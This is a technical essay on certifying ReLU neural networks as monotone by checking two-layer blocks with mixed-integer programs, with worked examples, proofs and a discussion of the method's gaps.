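# Certifying deep networks as monotone by checking two-layer blocks separately, and what the method misses

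## Monotone networks and what it means to certify one

A neural network is monotone in an input if raising that input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. Lenders want this property in credit models because more debt should not make an applicant look safer, and it is also desirable in insurance pricing, medical diagnosis and house valuation. Ordinary training does not guarantee it. Certifying a network as monotone means proving that the property holds at every possible input. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) proposed certifying deep networks by dividing them into two-layer blocks and checking each block separately.

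### ReLU networks and their slopes

The method applies to ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The neurons stand in layers, each feeding the next. With two layers and one output the network computes

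$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + b_i),$$

where x is the list of inputs, w_i and b_i are the weights and bias of hidden neuron i, and a_i is the weight that carries this neuron's value into the final sum.

ReLU has two linear pieces, so the function is made of linear pieces that meet at creases. On each piece, the partial derivative of the output with respect to a given input is constant. Hidden neuron i is on when its weighted sum is positive. When on, it adds a_i times its weight on that input to the derivative, and when off, it adds nothing. The function can still be monotone if one of these products is negative, as long as the other neurons that are on at the same time add enough to offset it.

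Now pick out the inputs in which the output should never fall. These are the monotone features; write x_α for their values and x_¬α for the values of all the other inputs. The inputs range over a box, which is simply a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Liu and colleagues define f as monotone in x_α if

$$f(x_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \le f(x'_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \quad \text{whenever } x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha,$$

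for all values in the box, where the inequality between two lists has to hold in every coordinate. If the output should go down as an input goes up, as default risk should with income, flipping the sign of that input brings it under the same definition. In terms of slopes, the network is monotone on the box exactly when no monotone feature has a negative slope anywhere in it. (At a crease the slope does not exist, but the function is continuous there, so it is enough to look at the pieces on either side.)

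### A score that falls when the risk rises

Liu and colleagues used several datasets, including one of loans from the lending platform Lending Club. The predicted chance of default should not fall as the number of bankruptcies on record or the ratio of debt to income goes up, and it should not rise with credit score, income or length of employment. Suppose a lender's network predicts less risk as the debt ratio goes from 38 to 42 per cent. An applicant at 38 per cent can then improve her chances of getting a loan by taking on more debt. She could discover this through a few trial applications, without knowing how the network works inside. Even if nobody exploits the flaw, an applicant may lose out to someone who is identical except for owing more. Liu and colleagues call deliberate exploitation "monotonicity attacking". The attacker looks for a second input that is no higher on any monotone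 feature, agrees on everything else, and still gets a higher output.

How far regulators require monotonicity is less clear. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, writes that regulation imposes it in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, makes a more careful claim about credit: supervisory guidance calls for risk models that are conceptually sound and explainable, lenders usually apply directional constraints to scorecard features rather than to every raw input, and the strict version is "a normative commitment". Tan's reading is probably safer because it rests on named guidance documents. In a companion paper, *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026), Tan still gives a practical reason for strictness.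 An exposure score often feeds other models, which cannot correct a violation in the score. The constraint therefore has to hold for every input, not just on average over a validation set.

Monotonicity also need not reduce accuracy much, at least in the tree-based models that many lenders use. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared such models with and without the constraint on five public credit datasets and found that it lowered AUC, a standard measure of how well a score ranks defaulters above everyone else, by between roughly zero and 2.9 per cent.

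Training a neural network on data with a monotone trend does not by itself make the network monotone. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) trained the best ReLU network they could find for each of four datasets, then searched for violations starting from the data points. In a dataset of cars, where mileage should fall with weight, engine displacement and horsepower, they found violations for up to half of the points. The highest share across all the datasets was 98 per cent.

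### The COMPAS example

Violations can also be hard to see. The COMPAS dataset holds the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years. Liu and colleagues used 13 features, four of which should only push the risk score up: prior adult convictions, juvenile felonies, juvenile misdemeanours and other convictions. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with a penalty against negative slopes, took one person from the data, and plotted the score against each of the four features, holding the other features fixed. All four plots looked monotone. Yet the network gave a higher risk score to a second input that was no higher on any of the four counts and otherwise identical.

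A toy network with two features shows how this can happen (the numbers are made up). Let p and q each run from 0 to 1, and let

$$f(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(p+q) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p-q).$$

At p = q = 1 the output is 1. It falls to ½ as either p or q alone is lowered to zero, so both plots look right. But when both are lowered to zero, the output is 2. In the half of the square where p + q is less than 1, which neither plot covers, the second neuron is on and the slope in each feature is ½ − 2 = −1.5.

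Checking one feature at a time can catch any joint violation, provided the check covers every setting of the other features. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a function is monotone in a set of features jointly if and only if no single feature has a violating pair of inputs. If we change the first COMPAS record into the second one feature at a time, the score must move the wrong way at some step. That step starts from a mixture of the two records, which the plots through the first person do not include.

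### Why testing proves nothing about the box

More plots or test points still can't prove that a network is monotone. Changing the 1 in the toy network to 0.1 shrinks the region with negative slopes to a corner triangle with half a per cent of the area. A hundred random points will all miss it about six times in ten. With 13 inputs instead of two, the matching corner (where the inputs add up to less than 0.1) fills about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ of the box, so random testing has almost no chance of finding it.

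Checking monotonicity at real data points is no more reliable, because they occupy only part of the box. Penalties have the same weakness. *Monotonicity Regularization* (2022) reports that the choice of penalty determines where in the input space a network becomes monotone, and that earlier methods achieved monotonicity only in a small volume of that space.

A directed search works better than testing random points. A common method is projected gradient descent, which follows the slopes towards a violation while staying inside the box. Finding a violation proves that the network is not monotone, but the search can miss violations that exist, so a failed search does not prove that the network is monotone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose makers planted counterexamples that searches of this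 kind have trouble finding. They built it because, on hard instances where nobody can find a counterexample, there is usually no way to tell whether a verifier's claim is right.

Certification requires a test whose positive result proves that a network is monotone. The test is sound if it never certifies a network that isn't monotone, and complete if it certifies every network that is; *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the same definitions for verification in general. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a test that rejects every network is sound and one that certifies every network is complete. For a lender, soundness matters first, because a certificate from an unsound test does not guarantee that the network is monotone, while an incomplete test only rejects some monotone networks.

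When an incomplete test rejects a network, the network may or may not be monotone. *FAME* (2026) counts exact solvers as complete, including those for mixed-integer linear programs (optimisation problems with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers). Methods that use approximate bounds can be sound and still fail to prove something true because the bounds are too loose.

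### Two older routes, and one between them

The first way to get a monotone network is to constrain its weights so that it must be monotone. If no weight is negative, raising an input can never lower the output of any neuron, or of the network as a whole. Archer and Wang used constraints of this kind in 1993. With ReLU, this severely limits what the network can represent, because a ReLU network with non-negative weights is always convex, so its slope in an input can never shrink as that input rises. In a risk score, for example, the first conviction could never add more than the tenth conviction does.

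Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, avoided this by constraining the signs of the weights, dividing the neurons into groups, and taking the maximum within each group and then the minimum over the groups. He proved that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes to any desired accuracy. Deep lattice networks, which came later, interpolate between the entries of look-up tables. The size of each table grows as 2^D, where D is the number of features it covers.

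Liu and colleagues found designs like these too restrictive or too complicated. That objection was reasonable in 2020, but later work has weakened it. *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) limits how steeply a network's output can change with each input to some λ, then adds λ times each monotone feature to the output, so the slope in each of those features is at least zero. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025), Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto proved that ReLU networks with at least four layers can approximate any monotone function if their weights are all non-positive instead of non-negative.

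The second route keeps the network's architecture and changes its training. Sill and Abu-Mostafa (1996), in *Monotonicity Hints*, worked with 666 credit card applications. They generated pairs of inputs that differed in one feature, and added to the training loss the square of any change in the output that went in the wrong direction. The meaning of the features was confidential, so they inferred the right directions from a linear model. On fresh pairs, the average violation fell from 0.005115 to 0.000020, a factor of about 250, but not to zero. The share of applicants the network misclassified fell from 24.6 to 21.8 per cent.

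*How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (Gupta, Shukla and colleagues, 2019) penalised negative slopes directly at the training points. It measured success as the share of data points for which the output never dropped as one feature was varied across its observed range. On census data about income, the penalised network scored 0.856, against 1.000 for a deep lattice network, so the output still fell somewhere for roughly one person in seven. On airline sales data it scored 0.985. Its advantage was speed, since training on the census data took 338 seconds, compared with 5,586 for the lattice network. Part of the shortfall may come from the penalty formula, which adds up the slopes over all the monotone features before checking for a negative value, so a steep positive slope for one feature can hide a negative slope for another.

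Liu and colleagues combined the ordinary network and penalty of this second route with the guarantee of the first. After training, a solver looks for the output's lowest slope with respect to any monotone feature anywhere in the box. If that slope is not negative, the network is certified as monotone. If the solver finds a negative slope or cannot rule one out, training starts again with a heavier penalty. Within about a year, *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* described this combination of penalty and certificate as the state of the art.

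A network that has passed a sound check is guaranteed to be monotone over the whole box, because the certificate covers all of it. Sartor and colleagues classify the method as "soft" monotonicity, together with plain penalties, and write that such methods do not guarantee monotonicity. That is wrong for a network that has passed, although there is no guarantee that training will eventually produce one.

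The search for the lowest slope is manageable for a network with two layers, but Liu and colleagues judged it intractable for deeper ones. They therefore cut a deeper network into blocks of two consecutive layers, each consisting of a linear map, a ReLU and another linear map. They check each block separately, on a box that contains all the values that can reach it. If every block is monotone, the whole network is too, because a chain of non-decreasing steps is non-decreasing.

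Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be monotone even if one of its blocks is not, and the block test will reject such a network. The question is how much the test loses by rejecting these networks, and whether training can make up for the loss.

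## The proof that monotone blocks make a monotone network

Number the layers of a deep ReLU network from 1 to 2K, and let W_j and b_j stand for the weights and biases of layer j. Block k consists of layers 2k − 1 and 2k, and it computes

$$g_k(h) = W_{2k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{2k-1}h + b_{2k-1}) + b_{2k},$$

where h is the list of values entering the block. The whole network applies the blocks in order, with a ReLU between each block and the next:

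$$f = g_K \circ \mathrm{ReLU} \circ g_{K-1} \circ \cdots \circ \mathrm{ReLU} \circ g_1 .$$

Every block except the last has many outputs, one for each interface neuron, which carries a value to the next block. Such a block is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. Liu and colleagues state without proof that f is monotone if all its blocks are. This can be proved briefly in two ways.

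### Induction and the chain rule

Suppose for now that every input feature is monotone. Take two inputs x and x′ with x ≤ x′ in every coordinate. If the corresponding values entering block k satisfy h ≤ h′, then g_k(h) ≤ g_k(h′) because the block is monotone. The ReLU after the block is nondecreasing, so it preserves this inequality for the values entering block k + 1. Since the inequality holds at the first block, it holds at every block, and at the last one it gives f(x) ≤ f(x′).

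The argument works for any kind of block, but each block must be monotone over all the values that can reach it. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses the same induction for single layers with non-negative weights.

The other proof works with slopes. Let J_k be the slope matrix of block k, whose entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j. A differentiable map on a convex set is monotone exactly when its slope matrix has no negative entry anywhere, as Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, note. By the chain rule, the slopes of the whole network are

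$$\nabla f(x)^\top = J_K\, D_{K-1}\, J_{K-1} \cdots D_1\, J_1,$$

where D_k is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each interface neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Multiplying matrices only multiplies and adds their entries, so a product of matrices without negative entries has no negative entries either.

The chain rule assumes differentiable functions, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that the formula still gives the true slope at almost every input if we count a neuron whose input is exactly zero as off. *Towards a regularity theory for ReLU networks* (2019) had already shown that the choice of slope at zero does not affect this result. The formula can still fail at single points. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals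 x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both neurons count as off and the formula gives 0. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that almost every ReLU network avoids this failure.

Isolated points where the slope is undefined don't matter, since only the slopes on the linear pieces count. If one block sends a whole region of inputs onto a crease of the next, we can take J_k from a neighbouring linear piece. The neurons stuck at zero don't respond to x in that region, so the product is the same whether we count them as on or off. The induction proof doesn't need this argument because it doesn't use slopes.

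Neither proof works in reverse. Two non-increasing functions, for example, also compose to a non-decreasing one, as Sartor and colleagues point out.

### When only some inputs are monotone features

The output usually doesn't have to be monotone in most of the input features. In the blog dataset that Liu and colleagues used, it has to be monotone in only 8 of 276. If every block had to be monotone in all its inputs, the network would be monotone in all 276 features.

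Simply dropping the requirement for some interface neurons is unsafe. Suppose the first block copies a monotone feature x into an interface neuron that has no requirement on it, and the second block outputs minus that neuron's value. Both blocks meet the remaining requirements, yet the network computes −x.

Each interface neuron must therefore be one of two types. A monotone neuron may depend on any input, but it must be non-decreasing in the monotone features. A free neuron may depend on the other inputs in any way, but it must not depend on the monotone features. In the next block, the monotone neurons replace the monotone features, the free neurons replace the other inputs, and the same rule applies. The induction now shows at each block that when the monotone features rise and the other inputs stay fixed, no monotone neuron falls and no free neuron changes.

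The chain rule gives the same result. If we list the monotone neurons first, the slope matrix of a block has the form

$$J_k = \begin{pmatrix} P_k & Q_k \\ 0 & R_k \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_k \ge 0,$$

where Q_k and R_k may have entries of any sign. Multiplying two such matrices gives

$$J_2J_1 = \begin{pmatrix} P_2P_1 & P_2Q_1 + Q_2R_1 \\ 0 & R_2R_1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the matrices preserves the zero block, and the top left corner, which holds the slopes in the monotone features, is a product of non-negative matrices. The matrices D_k only replace some rows with zeros. The last block has only the top row, because its output must be monotone.

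Liu and colleagues make half of the neurons at each interface monotone. They free the other half from this constraint by zeroing the weights that connect it to the monotone features. They describe this cut in a single sentence, but within a two-layer block it has to remove every path from a monotone feature to a free neuron, so a hidden neuron that feeds a free neuron can't take input from a monotone feature. Later blocks need the same cut between their monotone inputs and their free outputs.

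The proof works for any split, not just half and half, and even with no free neurons. That last case is close to a design by Runje and Shankaranarayana that *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes, in which sign constraints vary by feature only in the input layer and all later weights are non-negative. An unconstrained feature can raise or lower the first layer's outputs, but the later layers are all monotone. Liu and colleagues keep free neurons so that deeper layers can also model non-monotone effects of the unconstrained features.

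### Passing boxes from block to block

A block that is monotone for the values it actually receives may not be monotone for all real numbers, so the test needs a range for each block. Liu and colleagues scale the network's inputs to lie between 0 and 1, which gives the first box. They compute the bounds for later layers recursively from the earlier ones, which is interval arithmetic. If each input h_j of a neuron lies between l_j and u_j, the neuron's weighted sum is at least

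$$\sum_{w_j>0} w_j l_j + \sum_{w_j<0} w_j u_j + b,$$

because the worst case puts inputs with positive weights at their lower bounds and inputs with negative weights at their upper bounds. Swapping l and u gives the upper bound. A ReLU then replaces both bounds with their own ReLU values, and the calculation moves on to the next layer.

The resulting box always contains every value that can occur, but usually also many that can't. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x). Each output lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their sum between 0 and 2, although the sum is always 1. The method keeps one interval per neuron and doesn't record how the neurons' values vary together. According to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), the bounds therefore widen with depth and often become useless in deep networks.

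*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the box computed layer by layer with the smallest box that contains all the outputs. Even the smallest box can include points that the network never outputs. If x ranges from 0 to 1 and two interface neurons both equal x, their values lie on the diagonal of the unit square, but the smallest box containing that diagonal is the whole square.

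A box that is too large can't make the test unsound. If a block is monotone on a box, it is monotone on every set of points inside it, including the set of values that really occur. The induction requires only that the box contain all of those values. Interval methods guarantee this because each step produces an outer approximation of what the layer can output, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) explains for bound propagation in general. If the box left some values out, the test could miss negative slopes there and would be unsound. A box that is too large may still make the test reject a network over a negative slope at values that never occur.

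Boxes are also convenient because the straight line between any two points in a box stays inside it. Non-negative slopes throughout the box are therefore enough to show that the block's outputs never decrease from a lower point to a higher one. The set of values that actually occur may be curved or have gaps, so a line between two of its points could leave the set.

When all of a block's inputs are monotone features and the block has passed its check, interval arithmetic is no longer necessary. Every output is lowest at the lower corner of the input box and highest at the upper corner, so evaluating the block at those two corners gives the smallest possible output box. In the example with ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), this gives exactly 1 instead of a range from 0 to 2. Alavi and colleagues use the same principle to certify the safety of monotone dynamical systems by checking the corners of boxes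 instead of whole regions. With free neurons, the corners give the worst case only for the monotone inputs.

### Networks with an odd number of layers

If the network has an odd number of layers, one layer has no partner. Liu and colleagues propose adding an identity layer on top, which passes the output through unchanged, and keeping its weights fixed during training.

Taken literally, this changes the network, because a ReLU now sits between the old output and the new layer and turns negative outputs into zero. The certificate would then cover ReLU(f) instead of f, and it would miss any violation where f is negative. If a classifier converts f into a probability with the usual logistic function, those are the violations where the predicted probability is below one half.

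The identity y = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) from the slope example solves the problem. One copy of the old output neuron computes y, a second copy computes −y, and the new layer subtracts the second from the first after the ReLU. (Adding a constant large enough to keep the output positive, and subtracting it again at the end, works too.)

Either way, the padded block computes just the linear map of the leftover layer, so it is monotone only if that layer has no negative weight on a monotone input. Padding therefore leaves the layer as restricted as a one-layer block. None of the networks in the 2020 experiments needed padding, because they had one or three hidden layers, so two or four layers in total.

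### Why one layer is not enough

One-layer blocks would be much easier to check. The slopes of a linear map are its weights at every input, so the map is monotone exactly when none of its weights is negative. But if every input is a monotone feature and every layer has to pass this check, the whole network has non-negative weights and is therefore convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and a ReLU keeps it convex by taking the larger of its input and zero.

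With two layers, a block can have negative weights as long as something else outweighs them. Suppose a lender wants a risk score to follow the worse of two warning signs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One two-layer block can do this:

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1) - 1 .$$

The second neuron is always on, so together with the −1 it contributes x₂. When x₁ is larger than x₂, the first neuron is on, so the slope in x₁ is 1 and the slope in x₂ is −1 + 1 = 0. When x₂ is larger, the first neuron is off and the slopes are 0 and 1. No slope is negative, so the block is monotone, even though x₂ has a negative weight in the first neuron.

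The maximum is convex, so convexity doesn't explain why non-negative weights can't produce it. *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) identifies a further restriction. In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, raising an input can switch neurons on but never off, and every neuron that is on adds a non-negative amount to the slopes. Raising one input therefore can't reduce the slope in that input or any other. The maximum violates this because its slope in x₁ falls from 1 at (0.4, 0.1) to 0 at (0.6, 0.9), where both inputs are higher.

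From this they proved that ReLU networks of any depth or width with non-negative weights cannot even approximate the maximum of two inputs on the unit square. Let ε be the average error of such a network over the square.

- Where x₁ lies between ¼ and ½ and x₂ is at most ¼, the maximum equals x₁. An average error of ε forces the network to have a slope in x₁ of at least 1 − 512ε somewhere in this region.
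- Where x₁ lies between ½ and ¾ and x₂ is at least ¾, the maximum equals x₂. Here the network must have a slope in x₁ of at most 512ε somewhere.

Every point in the upper region is at least as high in both coordinates as every point in the lower one, so the slope in x₁ can't be smaller there. Hence 1 − 512ε ≤ 512ε, which means ε is at least 1/1024. The best achievable error is probably a good deal larger, but adding neurons or layers cannot bring it below this bound.

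Requiring non-negative weights can also increase the depth needed to compute a function. For every n, Bakaev and colleagues constructed a function of n inputs that needs n hidden layers if the weights must be non-negative, but only two in an unrestricted ReLU network. People who design monotone architectures have to work around such limits. Alavi and colleagues, who cite the convexity problem, built the maximum of the inputs into their network as a feature.

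### The sign check

The sign check allows negative weights and needs no solver. A path is a route from an input to the output through one neuron in each hidden layer. The check multiplies the weights along every path that starts at a monotone feature, and it certifies the network if none of the products is negative. Expanding the matrix product in the chain rule shows that the slope in a feature is the sum of these products over the paths whose neurons are all on. If no product is negative, the slope can't be negative at any depth, whichever neurons are on.

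Liu and colleagues state this condition correctly for paths, but then make a slip when they illustrate it with a two-layer network W₂ReLU(W₁x). They write that the network is monotone if the matrix W₂W₁ has no negative entries, on the grounds that each entry is the product of the weights on a path. In fact each entry is a sum over all the paths between one input and one output, and a positive path can hide a negative one. Take

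$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

Here W₂W₁ = 2 − 1 = 1, which is positive. But for x between 0 and ½ only the second neuron is on, and the output falls with slope −1. The matrix product gives the slope only when all the neurons are on.

The claim is false even without biases, which the paper's illustration omits. The network −ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(−x) has the matrix product −1 + 2 = 1, but it equals −x for every positive x, so it decreases there. The error doesn't affect the paper's certificates, which come from a solver, not from checking signs.

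The maximum fails the sign check because the path from x₂ through the first neuron has the product −1. No other two-layer network that computes the maximum exactly would pass either. The function has a crease along x₁ = x₂, and only a neuron whose weights on x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs can produce it, so one of that neuron's two paths to the output is negative.

Stacking blocks removes this limit, at least for approximation. Two negative weights in a row make a positive path, and they turn the ReLU between them into −ReLU(−y), the smaller of y and zero, which is concave where ReLU is convex. The four-layer networks with non-positive weights from Sartor and colleagues, which can approximate any monotone function, consist of two blocks that each pass the sign check. In an equivalent construction, the weights are non-negative and the activations alternate between ReLU and −ReLU(−y). The first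 hidden layer divides the input space into half-spaces, and the second forms intersections of them. The third marks the regions where the target function has reached a given level, and the output layer adds up the levels.

This result is a better argument for two-layer blocks than the one Liu and colleagues give, which is that two-layer networks can approximate any bounded continuous function. That approximation theorem is about unconstrained networks, which can stay close to a monotone function without being monotone themselves.

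It also means that the case for using a solver instead of signs has to rest on how large the networks must be and how easily they train, not on what stacked blocks can approximate. The construction uses very steep weights and a number of neurons that grows with the number of points to fit. Sartor and colleagues warn that non-positive weights make training sensitive to its starting point. For example, if the biases start at zero and the inputs are non-negative, every neuron in the first hidden layer outputs zero.

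Ordinary training with a monotonicity penalty tends to produce networks that the sign check would reject. Liu and colleagues counted the negative paths in four of their networks, which differed in structure and training data:

| Network | Paths | Negative paths | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100,000 | 42,972 | 43% |
| B | 400 | 113 | 28% |
| C | 160 | 47 | 29% |
| D | 50,000 | 21,344 | 43% |

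The networks may not have needed their negative paths, since other weights might have fitted the data equally well. But certifying the networks with their existing weights requires showing that the positive paths outweigh the negative ones for every combination of neurons that can be on together. To show this, a solver has to find the lowest slope of each block.

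## Checking one two-layer block exactly, and the measured cost

A block is monotone if each of its outputs is, so we can check the outputs one at a time. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect slopes, each output is a two-layer network with hidden weights w_i, biases b_i and output weights a_i, as in the first section, except that x now stands for the values entering the block. Let z_i be 1 when hidden neuron i is on and 0 when it is off. The slope in input ℓ is then

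$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_\ell} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, w_{i,\ell}\, z_i .$$

The check needs the lowest value of this sum anywhere in the box. Trying every combination of on and off neurons is infeasible, since a hundred neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations. Most can't occur, but a hundred creases can still cut a box with 13 inputs, the number in COMPAS, into about 8 × 10¹⁵ regions. Checking them all at a billion per second would take three months. Liu and colleagues instead wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), because good solvers for such programs already exist.

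### Two inequalities for each neuron

Let l_i and u_i be the lowest and highest values that the weighted sum of neuron i takes on the box. The interval formula from the previous section gives both exactly, since a single weighted sum reaches its extremes at corners of the box. Two inequalities then tie z_i to the input:

$$w_i^\top x + b_i \le u_i z_i, \qquad w_i^\top x + b_i \ge l_i(1-z_i), \qquad z_i \in \{0,1\}.$$

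If z_i = 0, the first inequality requires the weighted sum to be at most zero, and the second only requires it to be at least l_i, which is always true. If z_i = 1, the second requires the sum to be at least zero, and the first is always true. So z_i must be 1 when the sum is positive and 0 when it is negative.

The program for input ℓ is

$$U_\ell = \min_{x,\,z}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, w_{i,\ell}\, z_i \quad \text{subject to these inequalities, with } x \text{ in the box.}$$

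The products a_i w_{i,ℓ} are fixed numbers, so the objective is linear in z, and the constraints are linear in x and z together. We solve one such program for each monotone input and certify the output if none of the minima is negative. If a minimum is negative, the solver also returns the x where it occurs, and we can look for a violation there.

Each neuron needs at most one of its two inequalities. If its product a_i w_{i,ℓ} is positive, minimising already pushes z_i towards 0, so only the inequality that forces z_i up to 1 is needed. If the product is negative, only the other inequality is needed. A neuron whose product is zero drops out of the program for that input.

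Liu and colleagues also give a program for checking a single record, such as one applicant's. If there is a monotonicity attack on that record, like the pair in the COMPAS example, the program finds the most successful one. One reviewer of the paper thought this program unnecessary, because a certificate for the whole box covers every record in it. But if a network fails the whole-box check, the program could still be useful for finding out which applicants the flaw affects.

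### The maximum, worked by hand

The previous section wrote the maximum of two warning signs on the unit square as

$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1) - 1 .$$

The first neuron's weighted sum ranges from −1 to 1 and the second's from 1 to 2. The second neuron can never be off, so we can set z₂ = 1 before the solver starts. That leaves one binary variable, z₁, with the inequalities

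$$x_1 - x_2 \le z_1, \qquad x_1 - x_2 \ge z_1 - 1 .$$

The slope in x₁ is z₁, because x₁ has no weight in the second neuron. It reaches its minimum of 0 where the first neuron is off, for example at (0.2, 0.7). The slope in x₂ is −z₁ + z₂ = 1 − z₁, which reaches its minimum, also 0, where the first neuron is on, for example at (0.7, 0.2). Neither minimum is negative, so the check certifies the block, even though the block fails the sign check.

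Setting variables in advance saves less work in trained networks. *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation* (2026) reports that in unconstrained networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 64 neurons, almost every neuron could be either on or off somewhere in the input box. This leaves nearly all the binary variables to the solver.

### Branch and bound

*Introduction and Concepts* describes branch and bound as the most widely used algorithm for MILP problems. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* explains how it works in the commercial solver that Liu and colleagues used.

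The solver first drops the requirement that the z_i be whole numbers and lets each take any value from 0 to 1. The result, called the relaxation, is an ordinary linear program and is quick to solve. Its minimum can't be higher than the true one, because it allows every solution of the original problem and some others. If all the z_i happen to come out as 0 or 1, the solver has finished. Otherwise it picks a fractional z_i and splits the problem into two, one with z_i = 0 and one with z_i = 1, then treats each in the same way. It can stop splitting a branch when

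- the relaxation there has no solution,
- its solution has only whole numbers, or
- its minimum is no lower than the best whole-number solution found so far.

The maximum needs no splitting, since z₁ and 1 − z₁ can't be negative even when z₁ is a fraction. For an example that does, take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac14) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

which is flat up to ¼, rises until ½ and is flat again after that. Its slope is z₁ − z₂. The second neuron is on only where the first is on too, so the slope is never negative. The solver establishes this in a few steps:

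| Problem | Lowest slope in the relaxation | Where it occurs |
|---|---:|---|
| Nothing set | −2/3 | x = ½, z₁ = 1/3, z₂ = 1 |
| z₁ = 0 | −1/2 | x = ¼, z₂ = ½ |
| z₁ = 1 | 0 | x ≥ ½, z₂ = 1 |
| z₁ = 0, z₂ = 0 | 0 | x ≤ ¼ |
| z₁ = 0, z₂ = 1 | no solution | |

The first relaxation is inaccurate because it allows the first neuron to be one third on while the second is fully on. Setting z₁ = 0 limits x to at most ¼, where the second neuron can be at most half on. Setting z₂ as well removes the remaining error. The lowest slope is 0, so the function passes.

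Relaxations can be much looser than this. In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis used a similar program to find how steep small deep networks can get. On networks trained on synthetic data, with the unit cube as the box, the relaxation alone overestimated the maximum steepness by 362 per cent on average.

### Stopping the solver early

The true minimum is either the best solution found so far or in a branch that the solver has not yet split or ruled out. The lowest relaxation value among the current branches is therefore always a valid lower bound on the minimum, as Gurobi notes. In the example, a solver stopped after the first split would return −½, a correct bound that doesn't settle whether the function is monotone. After the second split, the bound is 0, so the function passes the check.

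If the lowest slope is well above zero, the lower bound may become non-negative long before the solver finds the minimum. Gurobi's BestBdStop setting can stop the solver at that point. A reply to Selina in the Gurobi support forum thread *Using BestBdStop on model* explains that stopping once the lower bound reaches zero is enough to prove that an objective is never negative.

Stopping the solver early can lead to extra training, but it can't produce a false certificate. The method certifies a network only if the solver finds a lower bound of at least zero on the slope. Such a bound rules out negative slopes everywhere in the box, including the branches that the solver never explored in detail. If the solver stops with a negative lower bound and has found no negative slope, it hasn't determined whether the network is monotone, and training starts again. One reviewer of the paper by Liu and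 colleagues argued that early stopping removes the guarantee, because the network might not be monotone even if the solver has found no violation by then. The reviewer is right that an unsuccessful search proves nothing, but the method doesn't rely on one. Liu and colleagues replied that they had in any case solved all their two-layer problems to completion.

### Where the program is too pessimistic

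The two inequalities allow both values of z_i when the weighted sum is exactly zero, so they are not quite equivalent to the statement that z_i is 1 exactly when the sum is at least zero, although Liu and colleagues present them that way. The ambiguity is harmless when only one neuron is on its crease, because each value describes the function on one side of the crease, but it becomes a problem when several neurons switch at the same point.

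Consider this function on the interval from −1 to 1:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 6 .$$

The first neuron is always on and contributes 3x + 6. The other two together contribute −2x, whichever of them is on. The function is therefore just x, and its slope is 1 everywhere. But the program minimises

$$3 - 2z_2 - 2z_3 ,$$

and at x = 0 the inequalities allow z₂ = z₃ = 1. The program reports a lowest slope of −1 and rejects a function that is clearly monotone. No actual x has both neurons on.

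This is the chain-rule failure from the previous section in another form. Jordan and Dimakis exclude it with a condition called general position, which requires each additional neuron to reduce by one the dimension of the set of inputs where the neurons' weighted sums are all zero. With two inputs, the creases of the first hidden layer are lines, and at most two may pass through any point. With one input, the creases are points, and no two may coincide. The example breaks this rule because the creases of the second and third neurons are both at x = 0.

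If k creases meet at a point in a network in general position, all 2^k combinations of on and off occur in the regions around that point. So whatever values the solver gives the z_i there, the network has the corresponding slope in one of those regions. Almost every ReLU network is in general position, which is why the chain-rule failure is rare.

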